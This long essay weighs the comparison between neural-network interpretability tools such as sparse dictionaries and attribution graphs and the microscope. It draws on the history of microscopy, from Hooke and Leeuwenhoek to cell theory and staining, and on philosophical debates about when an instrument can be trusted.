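# The microscope comparison in neural network interpretability: how to judge what a tool shows

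## The comparison with the microscope, and the tools it is made for

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how the insides of trained neural networks turn an input into an output. Programmers set up a network and a training procedure, but the training adjusts the network's billions of numbers, so nobody writes the steps the network follows. Researchers have built tools for looking inside trained networks, and they often compare these tools to the microscope, which showed biologists cells and so gave them a new kind of thing to study.

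Early users of the microscope had to learn to tell what was in the specimen from what the lens or the preparation had produced. Anyone who studies a neural network with one of the new tools has to learn to tell what is in the network from what the tool has produced.

### What there is to look at

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces one new token at a time. It converts the input tokens to numbers, which pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains many units called neurons. Each neuron's value, called its activation, depends on the input. The weights, which stay fixed after training, determine how strongly one neuron's activation affects another's. In today's language models, attention layers move information between token positions, while multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process the information at each position.

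A researcher with the model's files can read all of these numbers but learns very little from them alone. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the inside of a model as "vast matrices of billions of numbers" in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties or concepts that the model itself represents. They suppose that a feature is usually a direction in the model's activations, meaning a particular combination of neurons, but sometimes a single neuron represents one. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an image-recognition network called InceptionV1 and found neurons that respond to curves at one particular angle. They also found a neuron that responds to cars, whose incoming weights favour wheels at the bottom of its patch of the image and windows at the top.

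Many neurons are hard to describe this way. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues concluded that it was not detecting anything the three have in common. The car neuron suggested how this happens. The next layer has no dedicated car neuron, and the car signal is spread across several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture, later layers can still tell the signals apart, and the network uses fewer neurons. Superposition is the hypothesis that models do this on a large scale, representing more features than they have neurons by letting features share them. This is possible because a space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. Sharing neurons also makes a computation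 much harder to trace, since two connected neurons with five meanings each amount to 25 connections that nobody can consider one by one.

### What the two tools deliver

A sparse dictionary is a tool for undoing superposition. It gives the user a very long list of directions in the model's activations, each called a latent, only a few of which are active at any moment. For each latent, the user can look up the passages of text on which it is most active, work out what they share, and write a label. The user can then see which latents are active on any new passage. Amodei mentions a latent labelled "genres of music that express discontent" and says Anthropic found over 30 million latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from 2024. That is too many for people to label, so another AI system does it. He also thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which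 case the list omits most of them.

A latent is a unit that the tool reports, while a feature is something that is supposed to be in the model. Many papers use "feature" for both. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use "feature" because they think it better captures the computational role of these units, though they note that others say "latent". That is a reasonable preference, but using one word for both makes it easy to assume that the tool's units are the model's units, when researchers need to find out whether they are.

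An attribution graph shows, for a single prompt, which latents contributed to which others and to the output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents a graph of how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at "Austin" when the researchers gave it the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Latents for Dallas feed latents for Texas, and these together with latents for "capital" feed latents that promote the word "Austin". The graph also shows a more direct route from Dallas to the answer.

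To get such a graph, the researchers replace the model's MLP layers with the latents of a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse dictionary trained to reproduce those layers' outputs. This replacement model may reach the same answer as the original by different means. Error nodes in the graph stand for whatever the latents fail to reproduce, and they have no interpretation. Even for a short prompt, the full graph can have millions of connections, which is far too many to read. Ameisen and colleagues prune it automatically, which typically removes nine nodes in ten and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. Hundreds of nodes often remain, and a person groups them by hand until the diagram fits on a page. The Dallas diagram has therefore been through several rounds of selection and doesn't show the model's activations directly.

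Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the tool on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from these successes. In the successful cases, a trained reader usually has the overall picture within an hour or two, though checking it takes longer. Outsiders can now try the tool on models whose weights are public, using *circuit-tracer*, a free library that Anthropic announced in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). The library computes and displays a graph, and lets the user set latents to chosen values and see how the model's output changes. Users can also explore the graphs on a website, Neuronpedia.

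### The comparison as its authors make it

*Zoom In* still contains the fullest statement of the comparison. Olah and colleagues begin by observing that many turning points in science came when it "zoomed in". Microscopes led to cell biology, and X-ray crystallography, which let scientists see DNA, led to molecular biology. They say cell biology isn't just more careful zoology, because the objects of inquiry changed. They then ask whether the study of neural networks might be at a similar, if more modest, transition, and what would happen if people were willing to spend thousands of hours on individual neurons and weights.

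Olah and colleagues then list three claims, modelled on those the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839 in an early form of cell theory. Schwann claimed that the cell is the basic unit of living things, that it is both an entity in its own right and a building block of organisms, and that cells form freely, much as crystals do. The third claim was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues claim that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions, that weights connect features into circuits which people can study rigorously, and that similar features and circuits form in different models. They call their claims deliberately speculative, and they use Schwann's mistake to argue that a strong statement is worth making even if part of it turns out to be false.

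The two lists match less closely than the layout suggests. Schwann made a claim about how cells come into being, and the other list has no equivalent. Olah and colleagues say that the same features recur across models, but they don't say how training produces them.

Olah and colleagues close by defending this kind of work against the charge that it is too qualitative to be science. By their account, the microscope languished for around fifty years until Robert Hooke published his drawings, and the discovery of cells was itself a qualitative result. This argument is limited, since many qualitative results have led nowhere, but the essay does not depend on it. Olah and colleagues also want claims about circuits to be falsifiable, meaning that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when they edit its weights.

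In the same year, OpenAI, where Olah and his co-authors then worked, launched a website called OpenAI Microscope. It displayed images of what activates each neuron in every significant layer of eight vision networks (a later passage in the announcement says nine). The company called these networks "model organisms", after the few species that biologists study in depth. Visitors looked at images that others had already made, so the site was more like a collection of prepared slides than a microscope. It was still useful because each neuron had its own link. A reader who doubted that a particular neuron detected cars could look at that neuron, in the right version of the right network, within seconds.

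Five years later, researchers were applying the comparison to language models. Lindsey and colleagues write that new tools often drive progress in biology, and they hypothesise that features are the basic units of computation in models, as cells are the building blocks of living things. In a note, they warn against taking this likeness too literally, because cells are well defined while the notion of a feature "remains fuzzy". They use the microscope to excuse their tools' limits as well as to recommend the tools. "Like any microscope, our tools are limited in what they can see", they write, and they judge a microscope's worth ultimately by the discoveries it makes possible. They also want a tool that lets them look at the model "with as few assumptions as possible", so that what they find can surprise them.

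Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), written for the general public, called the method "a kind of AI microscope" and its results "AI biology", but acknowledged that some of the mechanisms the method shows may be artefacts of the tools. Amodei prefers the comparison with an MRI scanner, and hopes for a "brain scan" that would reliably find a wide range of faults in a model. This comparison is more ambitious, because doctors can read a scan only when they know what a healthy organ looks like, and nobody has yet worked out the equivalent for a language model.

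### Three claims that the comparison can carry

A person who calls one of these tools a microscope may mean that models contain structure worth looking at, that the tool shows that structure, or that looking at it will establish a science. These claims need different evidence, but it is easy to treat evidence for one as evidence for all three.

The claim that networks contain structure has the best support, at least in places. Olah and colleagues give seven lines of evidence for curve neurons. For example, the images they optimised to excite these neurons contain curves, and so do the photographs that excite them most. When the researchers rotated a curve, one neuron's response faded as the next one's grew. When they set the weights by hand, following their own account of how the detector works, the result behaved much like the original. All this is unlikely to be an accident. But curves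 are simple features in an early layer of a vision network, and this evidence doesn't show how much of a large model is structured in the same way. The online essay *Why I'm bearish on mechanistic interpretability* argues that the things that matter in the world leave only scattered traces in a network, which have no reason to gather in one place, and that studying weights is like trying to understand a king from his molecules. One commenter replied that this only calls for a different way of writing down the weights, one that need not line up with neurons or layers. The reply is correct, but it shows only that the structure could be there.

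Even when a structure is real, a tool can give a misleading reading of it. Olah (2023) gives an example in *Interpretability Dreams*. In a vision network, the layer just before the one that forms a dog-head detector has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A simple classifier trained on that earlier layer will predict dog heads very accurately, and its user will conclude that the layer has a dog-head feature when it has only the parts. Olah offers this as a reason to start from small pieces instead of testing a favourite hypothesis from the top down. A sparse dictionary avoids this particular mistake because it isn't trained to look for dogs, but its latents may still not be the pieces the network uses.

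The hope of a new science depends on questions that no single observation can settle, and the most important is whether different models share features. Olah and colleagues ask whether anyone would study cells in general if every species had cells with entirely different organelles and proteins. They admit that their own evidence for shared features was anecdotal and consisted of a couple of low-level features found in several vision networks. They also thought that the field resembled a science before it has a paradigm, meaning an agreed set of objects and methods. Lindsey and colleagues still called it pre-paradigmatic in 2025.

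New sciences do not always need a microscope. In a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues point out that classical genetics and the theory of evolution came from observing what was visible on the surface, and that researchers learned much of what they know about language models from behaviour alone. They also argue that the existing microscopes, though imperfect, are now good enough to answer many important questions. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) disagrees, blaming a flawed founding assumption for what it regards as years of failure. It cites a March 2025 announcement by Google DeepMind researchers that they were giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, the usual kind of sparse dictionary. Such a decision is much better evidence about whether a tool is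 worth the effort than about whether models have features.

### How a model differs from a specimen

Biologists needed the microscope because cells are too small to see, but nothing in a neural network is too small to record. Olah's *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists the advantages he has over neuroscientists, and the first is that he can record every neuron's response to as many stimuli as he likes. The hard part is decomposition, which means dividing this exact record into meaningful parts. Errors can come from a sparse dictionary dividing the record in the wrong places, rather than from lost detail as with a blurred lens. This makes the dictionary in some ways more like a theory of the specimen than a lens.

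Anyone who holds a network's weights can record its activations exactly, so more precise recording will not resolve doubts about a latent. This difference from microscopy should not be exaggerated. People need tools to make sense of billions of numbers, just as they need a microscope to study a cell, and microscopists also had to decide which marks in an image belonged together. People without the weights also lack exact access.

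A model is also a convenient specimen because researchers can copy it, run it again on the same input, and change one thing inside it while keeping the rest. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas latents on the Dallas prompt and switched on latents for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Early microscopists could not swap part of a living cell for its counterpart from another, so a reader of attribution graphs has less excuse for leaving a picture untested. However, experiments on one prompt leave open how general the mechanism is. The joint review describes attribution graphs as execution traces, which can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds any two numbers.

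The dictionary has no good counterpart in optics. Lens makers don't fit a lens to the specimen, but researchers train a sparse dictionary on the activations of the model they are studying, until it can rebuild those activations from a few latents at a time. Because the dictionary is trained to fit the activations, a good fit is not independent confirmation that the latents are real. The requirement that only a few latents be active also affects the result. To find a rhyme for "bent", models appear to use latents for words that end in "-nt", in "-en" and in "-es", along with one for the rhyme itself. The joint review leaves open whether the model really combines rough rules in this way or whether the transcoder has split up something simpler.

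Scientists routinely fit instruments and statistical models to their data, so fitting a dictionary does not by itself make its results suspect. The training rewards only accurate and sparse reconstruction, and nothing in the objective refers to Texas. A latent for Texas emerges anyway, and changing it changes the answer in the expected way, which is some evidence that the latent reflects something in the model. This evidence does not show that the model has exactly one such unit, or that another dictionary would learn a latent with the same boundaries.

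Features are also a less clear unit than cells. A cell has a boundary and makes more cells. In the discussion under *Why I'm bearish on mechanistic interpretability*, one participant pointed out that the mould penicillium turns food into more penicillium, which makes cells far more consequential than most small structures, and doubted that features are anything like that. Features also have no visible boundary. The glossary of *Zoom In* defines a feature as a scalar function of the input, and almost any rule that turns an input into a single number qualifies. *Zoom In* reserves "meaningful feature" for one that genuinely responds to a property someone can put into words. Lindsey and colleagues say that their notion of a feature is evolving as the tools improve, which is honest but a little worrying, because it is hard to check an instrument against a unit that changes with it. One of their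 Texas latents is active on text about the state's law and government, and there is no agreement on whether it is a feature of its own or part of a larger one.

The usual defence of working without a firm definition of "feature" is that biology began the same way. Schwann was wrong about where cells come from, and the concept of the cell survived the correction, so a field may only reach a firm definition late. That seems fair, but people could see cell walls, count cells and point to the same one before they had any theory of cells. Of the differences between cells and features, this one weakens the comparison most, because the question "is this feature really in the model?" has no settled meaning until "feature" has one. Narrower questions can be answered without a definition. Researchers studying curve neurons learned a lot by asking what makes a unit fire, what else might make it fire,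 and what the next layer does with its output.

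## What new instruments did for biology, and how long it took

Olah and colleagues date the microscope's success to 1665, when Robert Hooke published *Micrographia* after years of slow progress in the field. In *Microscopes* (1983), the philosopher Ian Hacking places the slow period after Hooke. He writes that the instrument hardly improved, that little new knowledge followed the first excitement, and that people found few truly memorable facts with it before about 1860. Both delays could have happened, but they suggest different advice for people who fund or build tools for looking inside neural networks. If Hooke's book was the turning point, a new field mainly needs striking pictures and people willing to look at them. But if such pictures led to little for two centuries, the field also needs other things, which would be useful to identify.

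### Hooke's drawings and Leeuwenhoek's animals

Hooke ran experiments for the Royal Society, a scientific society in London. His book sold very well, largely because of its drawings. Most of them enlarged things that readers could already see, but *The discovery of microorganisms by Robert Hooke and Antoni Van Leeuwenhoek* (Gest, 2004) notes that the book also contains the first published picture of a microorganism, a mould. In cork, which is dead plant tissue, Hooke saw rows of empty, boxy spaces and called them cells, after the small rooms of a monastery. The theory that all plants and animals are made of cells came more than 170 years later.

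In October 1676 Antoni van Leeuwenhoek, a Dutch tradesman, wrote to the Royal Society that a drop of water in which pepper had soaked held more than a million living creatures. He had seen them through microscopes he made himself, each with a single tiny lens, and he refused to explain how he used them. *The unseen world* (Lane, 2015) describes the reaction to his letter. The Society asked for his method so that others could confirm the observations, but he instead sent testimonies from eight respectable people, including a minister and a notary. The astronomer Christiaan Huygens suspected "illusions of his sight". The botanist Nehemiah Grew tried to find the animals on the Society's behalf and failed, so in October 1677 the members turned to Hooke.

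*Hooke's Three Tries*, from Lens on Leeuwenhoek, reprints the minutes of Hooke's attempts. On 1 November he put ordinary pump water into very thin glass pipes, which acted as extra lenses, and the members saw no animals. A week later he brought a better microscope, thinner pipes and improved lighting, along with rainwater in which peppercorns had steeped for two or three days. The members still saw no animals. On 15 November, when the pepper had steeped for nine or ten days, nine named members and various others watched the animals swim about, and the minutes record that no doubt remained.

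Hooke had spent much of his effort on the microscope, but the problem was probably the specimen. He later considered several possible reasons for his failures: a poor microscope, bad light, the cold season, or a difference between Holland and England. He thought it most likely that the animals had not yet bred. This is plausible because he was already certain that his microscope could show smaller things than the ones Leeuwenhoek described, and he first saw the animals when he went back to the same water on a warm day.

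Once the members agreed on what they had seen, they began to argue about where the animals came from. According to a fuller copy of the minutes in Lens on Leeuwenhoek's *Robert Hooke finally succeeded in replicating Leeuwenhoek's observations of little animals*, the architect Christopher Wren and others thought the animals arose without parents of their own kind. Hooke's side thought they hatched from eggs that had drifted in the air or stuck to the peppercorns. Wren proposed baking the pepper first, which ought to kill any eggs.

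Leeuwenhoek's discoveries did not lead to a science of microbes. According to Lane, biologists forgot most of them for about 150 years. In the 1750s Linnaeus, who classified most of the known living world, put all the microbes into a single genus called *Chaos*. Leeuwenhoek did not see what his discovery would mean for medicine either. *Antoni van Leeuwenhoek 1723–2023* recounts that in 1722, a year before he died, he wrote that he did not believe the microbes he had found caused smallpox or other diseases.

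Lane partly blames Leeuwenhoek's secrecy, and also the preference for compound microscopes, which have two or more lenses and at that time gave worse images. Hooke knew that single lenses were clearer but found they strained his eyes. In 1981 the microscopist Brian Ford found some of Leeuwenhoek's specimens in the Royal Society's library and photographed them through one of his surviving microscopes, which resolved details smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre. So an instrument good enough to show bacteria existed in the 1670s, but hardly anyone used one like it for a long time.

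### Two accounts of the eighteenth century

Hacking explains the long plateau mainly by bad optics. A lens with a spherical surface does not bring all rays to the same point, so a dot on the specimen becomes a smear. Red and blue light also focus at different distances, so the viewer sees a sharp red image on top of a blue blur. Newton had written that nobody could correct this second fault in a microscope, which discouraged people from trying. The remedy was to combine lenses made from two kinds of glass. In 1758 John Dollond took this idea from a more secretive inventor, and a court upheld his patent, but good achromatic (colour-corrected) microscopes took roughly another seventy years to arrive. In the meantime, wealthy people bought microscopes as toys. The box of ready-made slides could cost more than the microscope, because only experts could see anything without prepared slides.

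Hooke complained in the 1690s that Leeuwenhoek was the only person he knew of who used the microscope for anything other than "diversion and pastime". Many historians have since given much the same account.

Ratcliff (2009) disagrees in *The quest for the invisible*. He searched libraries and a hundred eighteenth-century journals and compiled a list of 2,900 titles, many unknown to earlier historians. In his account, scholars kept their microscopes after 1720 but gave up on observations that nobody else could repeat. Individual craftsmen made the instruments, so no two were quite alike, and only one person could look at a time. Researchers therefore turned to seeds and insects, which were small enough to be worth magnifying and large enough for other people to find. They returned to invisible creatures from the 1740s, when they had better ways of describing what they saw. Ratcliff argues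 that the work with lasting influence came from people who treated communication as a scientific problem, such as Abraham Trembley, who studied freshwater polyps. He adds that nineteenth-century users of achromatic lenses made heroes of the seventeenth-century pioneers and ignored the people in between.

A large number of publications shows that people were busy, but they may not have discovered much. Still, Ratcliff's explanation fits the Leeuwenhoek episode better than bad optics does. The Royal Society had difficulty in 1677 because only Leeuwenhoek knew how to see the microscopic animals.

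Foland's work also counts against the optical explanation. For *The Body through the Lens* (Foland, 2014), he repeated eighteenth-century observations with antique microscopes from an Oxford museum. The Naples physician Giovanni Della Torre had reported that blood corpuscles were spheres, and in the 1770s William Hewson corrected him, describing them as concave discs. Hewson used the same type of microscope as Della Torre, with weaker lenses. In the 1780s, the Russian doctor Daniel Samoilowits claimed to have seen tiny animals associated with bubonic plague. Using a microscope of the same make, Foland could see a relative of the plague bacterium. Samoilowits's report changed little because physicians had no germ theory to connect it to. Foland concludes that technical advances did not coincide with discoveries in medicine and anatomy during this period.

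These re-enactments show that the old lenses could form the images, but not how a doctor in the 1780s would have interpreted them. Foland had modern slides and stains, and he knew what a bacterium looks like.

Around 1800 the French anatomist Xavier Bichat would not allow a microscope in his laboratory. Hacking treats this as a natural response to blurred images, but Bichat's stated reason, that when people observe in obscurity "each sees in his own way", is also a complaint about observations that others cannot repeat. He still distinguished 21 kinds of tissue without a microscope, and is often regarded as the founder of histology, the study of tissues, as *Towards a Modernized Framework of Histology Teaching to Integrate Genetics* records. Foland found that French physiologists and clinicians of the time thought the microscope gave only optical evidence and could not show what a structure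 was for or what caused a disease, though they did not think it harmful.

### A correct unit with a false origin

Joseph Jackson Lister, a London wine merchant, began studying lenses in the 1820s. According to Bitesize Bio's *How History Shaped Modern Optical Microscopes, Part Two*, he discovered that changing the distance between lenses could reduce their aberrations, and he published his improvements in 1830. Tulley & Sons built him an achromatic microscope between 1830 and 1835 (illustrated in Hektoen International, 2023). Schickore (2007), in *The Microscope and the Eye*, treats the early nineteenth century as the crucial period, when the microscope's capabilities and uses expanded dramatically.

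The cell theory followed within a decade. In 1838 the botanist Matthias Schleiden published his account of plant cells, and Theodor Schwann extended it to animals in a book of 1838–39. Both worked in Berlin, where one of the best microscope makers of the time had his workshop. Better lenses probably helped produce the theory, but this is one case, and Foland's examples give us reason not to assume that a discovery came from the improvement just before it.

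The cell theory is also a problem for Hacking's claim that few memorable facts came before 1860. He calls his assessment subjective, and "few" allows exceptions, but they would have to include the cell theory, Leeuwenhoek's bacteria, and the capillaries Marcello Malpighi found in the seventeenth century, which explained how blood gets from arteries to veins. It seems more accurate to say that important discoveries were rare before 1860 and came much faster afterwards. The timing is a problem for Olah and colleagues too, because if Hooke's drawings were the turning point, it is odd that biologists took until the 1830s to make cells the basis of a theory.

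Schwann was right that plants and animals consist of cells, but wrong about how cells form. According to *The Schema and Organization of the Cell* (Liu, 2024), Schwann thought they formed in a structureless fluid, the cytoblastema. In his account, a tiny granule coagulates in the fluid, and a membrane develops around it to make a nucleus. The nucleus then turns the surrounding fluid into a second, larger membrane, and the resulting bag grows by taking in more fluid until it is a complete cell. Schwann's teacher, Johannes Müller, had already described tissues as forming from such a fluid, and Schwann only slightly changed Müller's name for it. Much of the mistake therefore came from what Schwann had learned before he looked, and a better lens might not have prevented it.

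Schwann's mistake about how cells develop was central to his theory. As *The Kantian account of mechanical explanation of natural ends* explains, what he called his cell theory was the claim that all parts of plants and animals share one principle of development. He put his speculations about the forces at work in cells in a separate part of the book. Biologists nevertheless dropped his account of development and kept the concept of the cell. Between 1850 and 1855, Robert Remak and Rudolf Virchow replaced his account with a theory borrowed from botanists, that cells come from the division of existing cells. The old view took some time to disappear. A respected American author still taught it in 1857, which *A Glance at the Rise and Progress of Cell Theories*, written in the nineteenth century, attributes to the great authority of Schleiden and Schwann.

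The definition of a cell also changed. Schwann defined it as a bag with a membrane and a nucleus. By the late 1850s, researchers studying developing muscle were struggling to find membranes around what otherwise looked like cells. In 1861 the anatomist Max Schultze proposed that a cell is a glob of protoplasm (the living contents) with a nucleus inside, and that it needs no membrane. The Viennese physiologist Ernst Brücke went further that year, arguing that it need not have a nucleus either. Biologists now know that cells do have membranes, so Schultze's correction was partly wrong. Plant cells have walls that are easy to see and count, but people argued for decades over what they were seeing in animals.

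### Dyes, blades and electron beams

Hacking dates the great leap in microscopy to around 1870. He gives some of the credit to Ernst Abbe, who worked out the optics, but thinks the most immediate cause was the arrival of aniline dyes, which chemists had developed to colour cloth. Living matter is mostly transparent, and the dyes made microbes and much else visible.

In an 1861 essay, as Liu describes it, Brücke had explained why transparency was such a problem by comparing the microscopist to a child looking at a jellyfish on the beach. The jellyfish is obviously a living animal with working parts, yet it looks like a lump of jelly because all its parts bend light by nearly the same amount. A stain helps because some parts absorb more of it than others and then bend light differently. Greater magnification would only enlarge the same view. In 1858, Brücke had looked at muscle fibres under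 polarised light, and they appeared much more complex than under an ordinary microscope, with regular coloured zones against a transparent background.

Other gains also had little to do with lenses. Hacking mentions microtomes for cutting specimens into thin slices, fixatives for preserving them, and purer sources of light. These made microscopy easier as well as more powerful. *The Microscope in Relation to Modern Biology*, an 1893 article in *The Hospital*, observed that anyone with ordinary manual skill could now do research that would have taxed the best investigators ten years earlier. It credits both the microscope and its accessory apparatus.

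Hacking's next great period begins about 1945, when biologists took up the electron microscope. Engineers in Berlin had built the first one in 1931. It forms images with a beam of electrons instead of light and can resolve far finer detail. But the beam needs a vacuum and passes only through very thin specimens, so biologists first had to learn how to preserve, dry and slice cells. The magnification was available years before most of the biological discoveries made with it, and preparing specimens was again a large part of the delay.

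In *A Short History of Plant Light Microscopy*, Somssich (2022) argues that each new kind of light microscope led to major breakthroughs in the life sciences. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Foland, who studied eighteenth-century medicine, while Somssich follows plant biology up to the present. The microscope may have mattered more once biologists had theories to apply it to and reliable ways to prepare specimens.

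### DNA, and an instrument that gave no picture

Olah and colleagues also mention X-ray crystallography, which helped to reveal the structure of DNA. Unlike a microscope, it produces a pattern of scattered X-rays, not a picture of the molecule. The experimenter sends the rays through a crystal or fibre, in which the same arrangement of atoms repeats many times, and photographs the pattern. The photograph records how strong the rays are at each point but not how the crests of the waves line up, so nobody can calculate the atoms' positions directly from it.

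X-ray photographs by Rosalind Franklin and her student Raymond Gosling indicated that DNA was a helix and gave its main dimensions, but left much of the structure open. Francis Crick and James Watson therefore built a model, combining measurements from the photographs with what chemists knew about the parts of DNA, and published the double helix in 1953. Earlier that year the chemist Linus Pauling, probably the best model builder of the time, had published an incorrect structure with three strands, working from poorer photographs.

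An attribution graph has more in common with Crick and Watson's model of DNA than with Hooke's drawings. It is a model that researchers have fitted to measurements, and more than one model may fit. Crick and Watson knew from chemistry how long a bond is and which atoms can sit next to each other, so they could rule out many structures that might otherwise have seemed reasonable. Researchers who train a cross-layer transcoder have no equivalent knowledge with which to rule out a particular set of latents.

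### What someone building interpretability tools could take from this

The history of staining suggests that work other than building larger dictionaries is also worth funding. Researchers can already record everything in a network, but its parts do not stand out, so a sparse dictionary is more like a stain than a lens. Less glamorous work may also bring large gains, such as choosing good prompts, finding better ways to prune and group a graph, and training people to read one. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on only about a quarter of their prompts. It would be worth finding out how many of the rest failed because of the prompt or the reader before blaming the dictionary. The history of staining is also a reason not to plan too narrowly, since the dyes came from research on colouring cloth, and a patron of microscopy in 1850 would have funded lenses instead.

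The history of Leeuwenhoek's animals is a good reason to let other people repeat a result. Anthropic has published its method, which Leeuwenhoek never did. But Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights are not public, so outsiders cannot reproduce the Dallas graph on the model it came from. They can only look for a similar mechanism in another model. If they fail to find one, they will have the same problem as Hooke, who did not know whether his microscope, his method or his water was at fault.

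Researchers who work with features can take some comfort from Schwann's example. Features could turn out to be a useful unit even if superposition is the wrong explanation of how models store them. But biologists kept the cell because it remained useful after the account of its origin had failed, and it is too early to know whether features will prove as useful.

The microscope's history is a weaker guide to timing. About seventy years separate Dollond's patent from Lister's paper, while biologists took less than twenty to correct Schwann. Interpretability researchers can copy their specimen exactly and send a new tool to anyone in a day, so they have no reason to expect delays of the same length. They also can't treat slow progress as a sign that success will come. Someone who called the microscope a toy in 1750 would have had decent evidence, but so would someone who said the same of an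 instrument that never became anything more. A laboratory that puts sparse autoencoders aside for now may be making a sensible choice, as Bichat probably was when he avoided the microscope.

The biggest weakness in all these inferences is the choice of cases. Olah and colleagues' examples of science zooming in, which also include atomic theory and neuroscience, are all successes, and people remember them for that reason. To estimate how often a promising new instrument leads to a new science, we would also need to count the instruments that excited people and led nowhere, and historians have much less reason to write about those. Even for the microscope, the best-documented case, Hacking emphasises dyes, Ratcliff emphasises communication and Foland emphasises the theories that users already had. Several of these changed during the same decades, so one history is not enough to separate their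 effects.

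## What can justify trusting an instrument

The Royal Society stopped doubting Leeuwenhoek's reports of tiny animals once its members had seen the animals through a microscope. They couldn't check what they saw with the naked eye, and nobody at the time understood microscopes as a modern physicist does. Philosophers disagree about whether people in that position are justified in believing what they see, and about what justifies them. Some of their arguments apply better than others to sparse dictionaries.

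### Doubts about things too small to see

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen takes the most cautious position, which he calls constructive empiricism. He holds that science aims only at theories that are right about everything observable, and that accepting a theory requires believing only that it is right about those things. By "observable" he means observable by people without instruments. As Hacking explains in *Microscopes*, van Fraassen counts the moons of Jupiter as observable because we could travel there and look, but not blood platelets, because nobody can ever see one with the naked eye. He draws the same contrast between a jet and an electron in a cloud chamber. Both leave a trail, but only the jet can be seen by looking ahead of it.

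In *Constructive Empiricism Now*, van Fraassen (2001) argues that how far we believe beyond our evidence is partly up to us. On this view, we may believe in platelets, but someone who stays agnostic about them is not being irrational. This claim is weaker than "microscope images are no reason to believe" and much harder to refute.

He also suggests thinking of microscope images as we think of rainbows, which he calls public hallucinations. Everyone can see a rainbow and cameras record it, but there is no arch in the sky, and two people standing apart see it in different places. The reflection of a tree in a lake is also a public hallucination, but it is a picture of something real. We know this because we can also look at the tree, and measure how the tree, the reflection and the eye line up. Van Fraassen says people assume that such relations hold for a microscope but have no way to measure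 them. He adds that he wouldn't much mind losing the argument over optical microscopes, as long as readers agreed about electron microscopes.

The distinction between what can and can't be seen matters little for neural networks, since nobody doubts that a model's activations exist. The analogy of comparing a reflection with the tree itself is more useful. Someone with a sparse dictionary can make a similar comparison by measuring the difference between the reconstructed activations and the original ones. But when they say that a latent corresponds to a feature, they have no separate view of the feature to compare it with.

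### The lettered grid

Hacking's best-known reply uses the tiny metal grids on which biologists mount a specimen to find the same spot under two different microscopes. Each square of the grid has a letter in it. The makers draw the grid large in pen and ink, shrink it photographically and deposit metal on the result. The finished disc is barely visible, but almost any kind of microscope shows the lines and letters they drew. Hacking says he knows the image is correct "because we made the grid to be just that way". Anyone who disagrees has to suppose that the shrinking went wrong and that a dozen kinds of microscope, using unrelated physical processes, all happen to produce the same false image.

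Van Fraassen replied in 1985 that Hacking's argument is circular, as Kusch (2015) explains in *Microscopes and the Theory-Ladenness of Experience in Bas van Fraassen's Recent Work*. We can know that the image is correct only if the shrinking preserved the pattern, and part of our evidence for that comes from microscopes. Hacking more or less admits this when he writes that we can check the manufacturing with the microscope. Van Fraassen also suggests that people may have adjusted the different microscopes until they agreed, in which case their agreement is no coincidence. Kusch thinks these replies succeed, but says they did not persuade most readers, including Hacking. Seager (1995), in *Ground Truth and Virtual Reality*, calls van Fraassen's answer "formally correct yet fundamentally unsatisfying".

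The argument is less circular than it looks, because a maker could shrink the grid in many small steps. We can check the first few by eye and use them to check a magnifying glass. We can then use the glass to check the next few steps, along with a weak microscope. We come to trust each instrument by checking it where its range overlaps with that of something we already trust. This won't persuade a determined agnostic, who can still hold that the shrinking process might change its character just where human eyesight gives out, but there is no particular reason to expect that.

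For a working scientist, the more serious limit is that the grid differs from a cell. The grid is metal, with sharp edges and strong contrast. A microscope that shows it correctly is reliable for grids, and probably for similar objects. Unlike the grid, a cell is mostly transparent, and biologists have often killed, stained and sliced it before they look.

Ernst Abbe's theory of the microscope raised the same question of whether a test on something simple and regular carries over to something complicated. Abbe worked out how an image forms when the specimen is a set of evenly spaced lines, such as the markings on a diatom (a microscopic alga), and inferred that images of irregular specimens form in the same way. A standard American textbook, Gage's *The Microscope*, objected in 1916 that ordinary use "never involves the conditions realized in these experiments". Hacking treats this as the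 complaint of people defending a dying theory. Abbe was right, but the objection was fair, because the answer depends on how the instrument works.

### Whether users need a theory

That seems to make trust depend on theory, which Hacking denies. He thinks people need theory to make a microscope but not to use one. For example, some microscopes put false fringes around objects. Biologists learn by practice to ignore them, though few know enough optics to explain them. Also, before Abbe, the accepted theory of the microscope was wrong, but people rightly believed much of what they saw through it.

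Hacking's most striking case is the field emission microscope, which gave images of large molecules. These seemed to confirm August Kekulé's 1865 proposal that the six carbon atoms in benzene form a ring. At first physicists thought they were seeing something like the molecules' shadows. Later they decided that the images came from diffraction, the bending and spreading of waves around an object. People went on believing the images, so he concludes that their confidence can't have come from the theory of the instrument.

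This case is weaker than it sounds. The only source Hacking gives is a correspondent, Heinz Post. Chemists had also expected rings since the nineteenth century, so their theory of the molecule could have sustained their belief in the images while the theory of the microscope changed. The case would be stronger if belief in an unexpected image had survived such a reversal.

In a contrasting example from Hacking, *Life* magazine printed an electron micrograph on its cover in 1947 as the first photograph of the gene. There may have been nothing wrong with the photograph, but the molecular biologist Gunther Stent later said that the title made no sense because nobody at the time understood well enough what a gene was.

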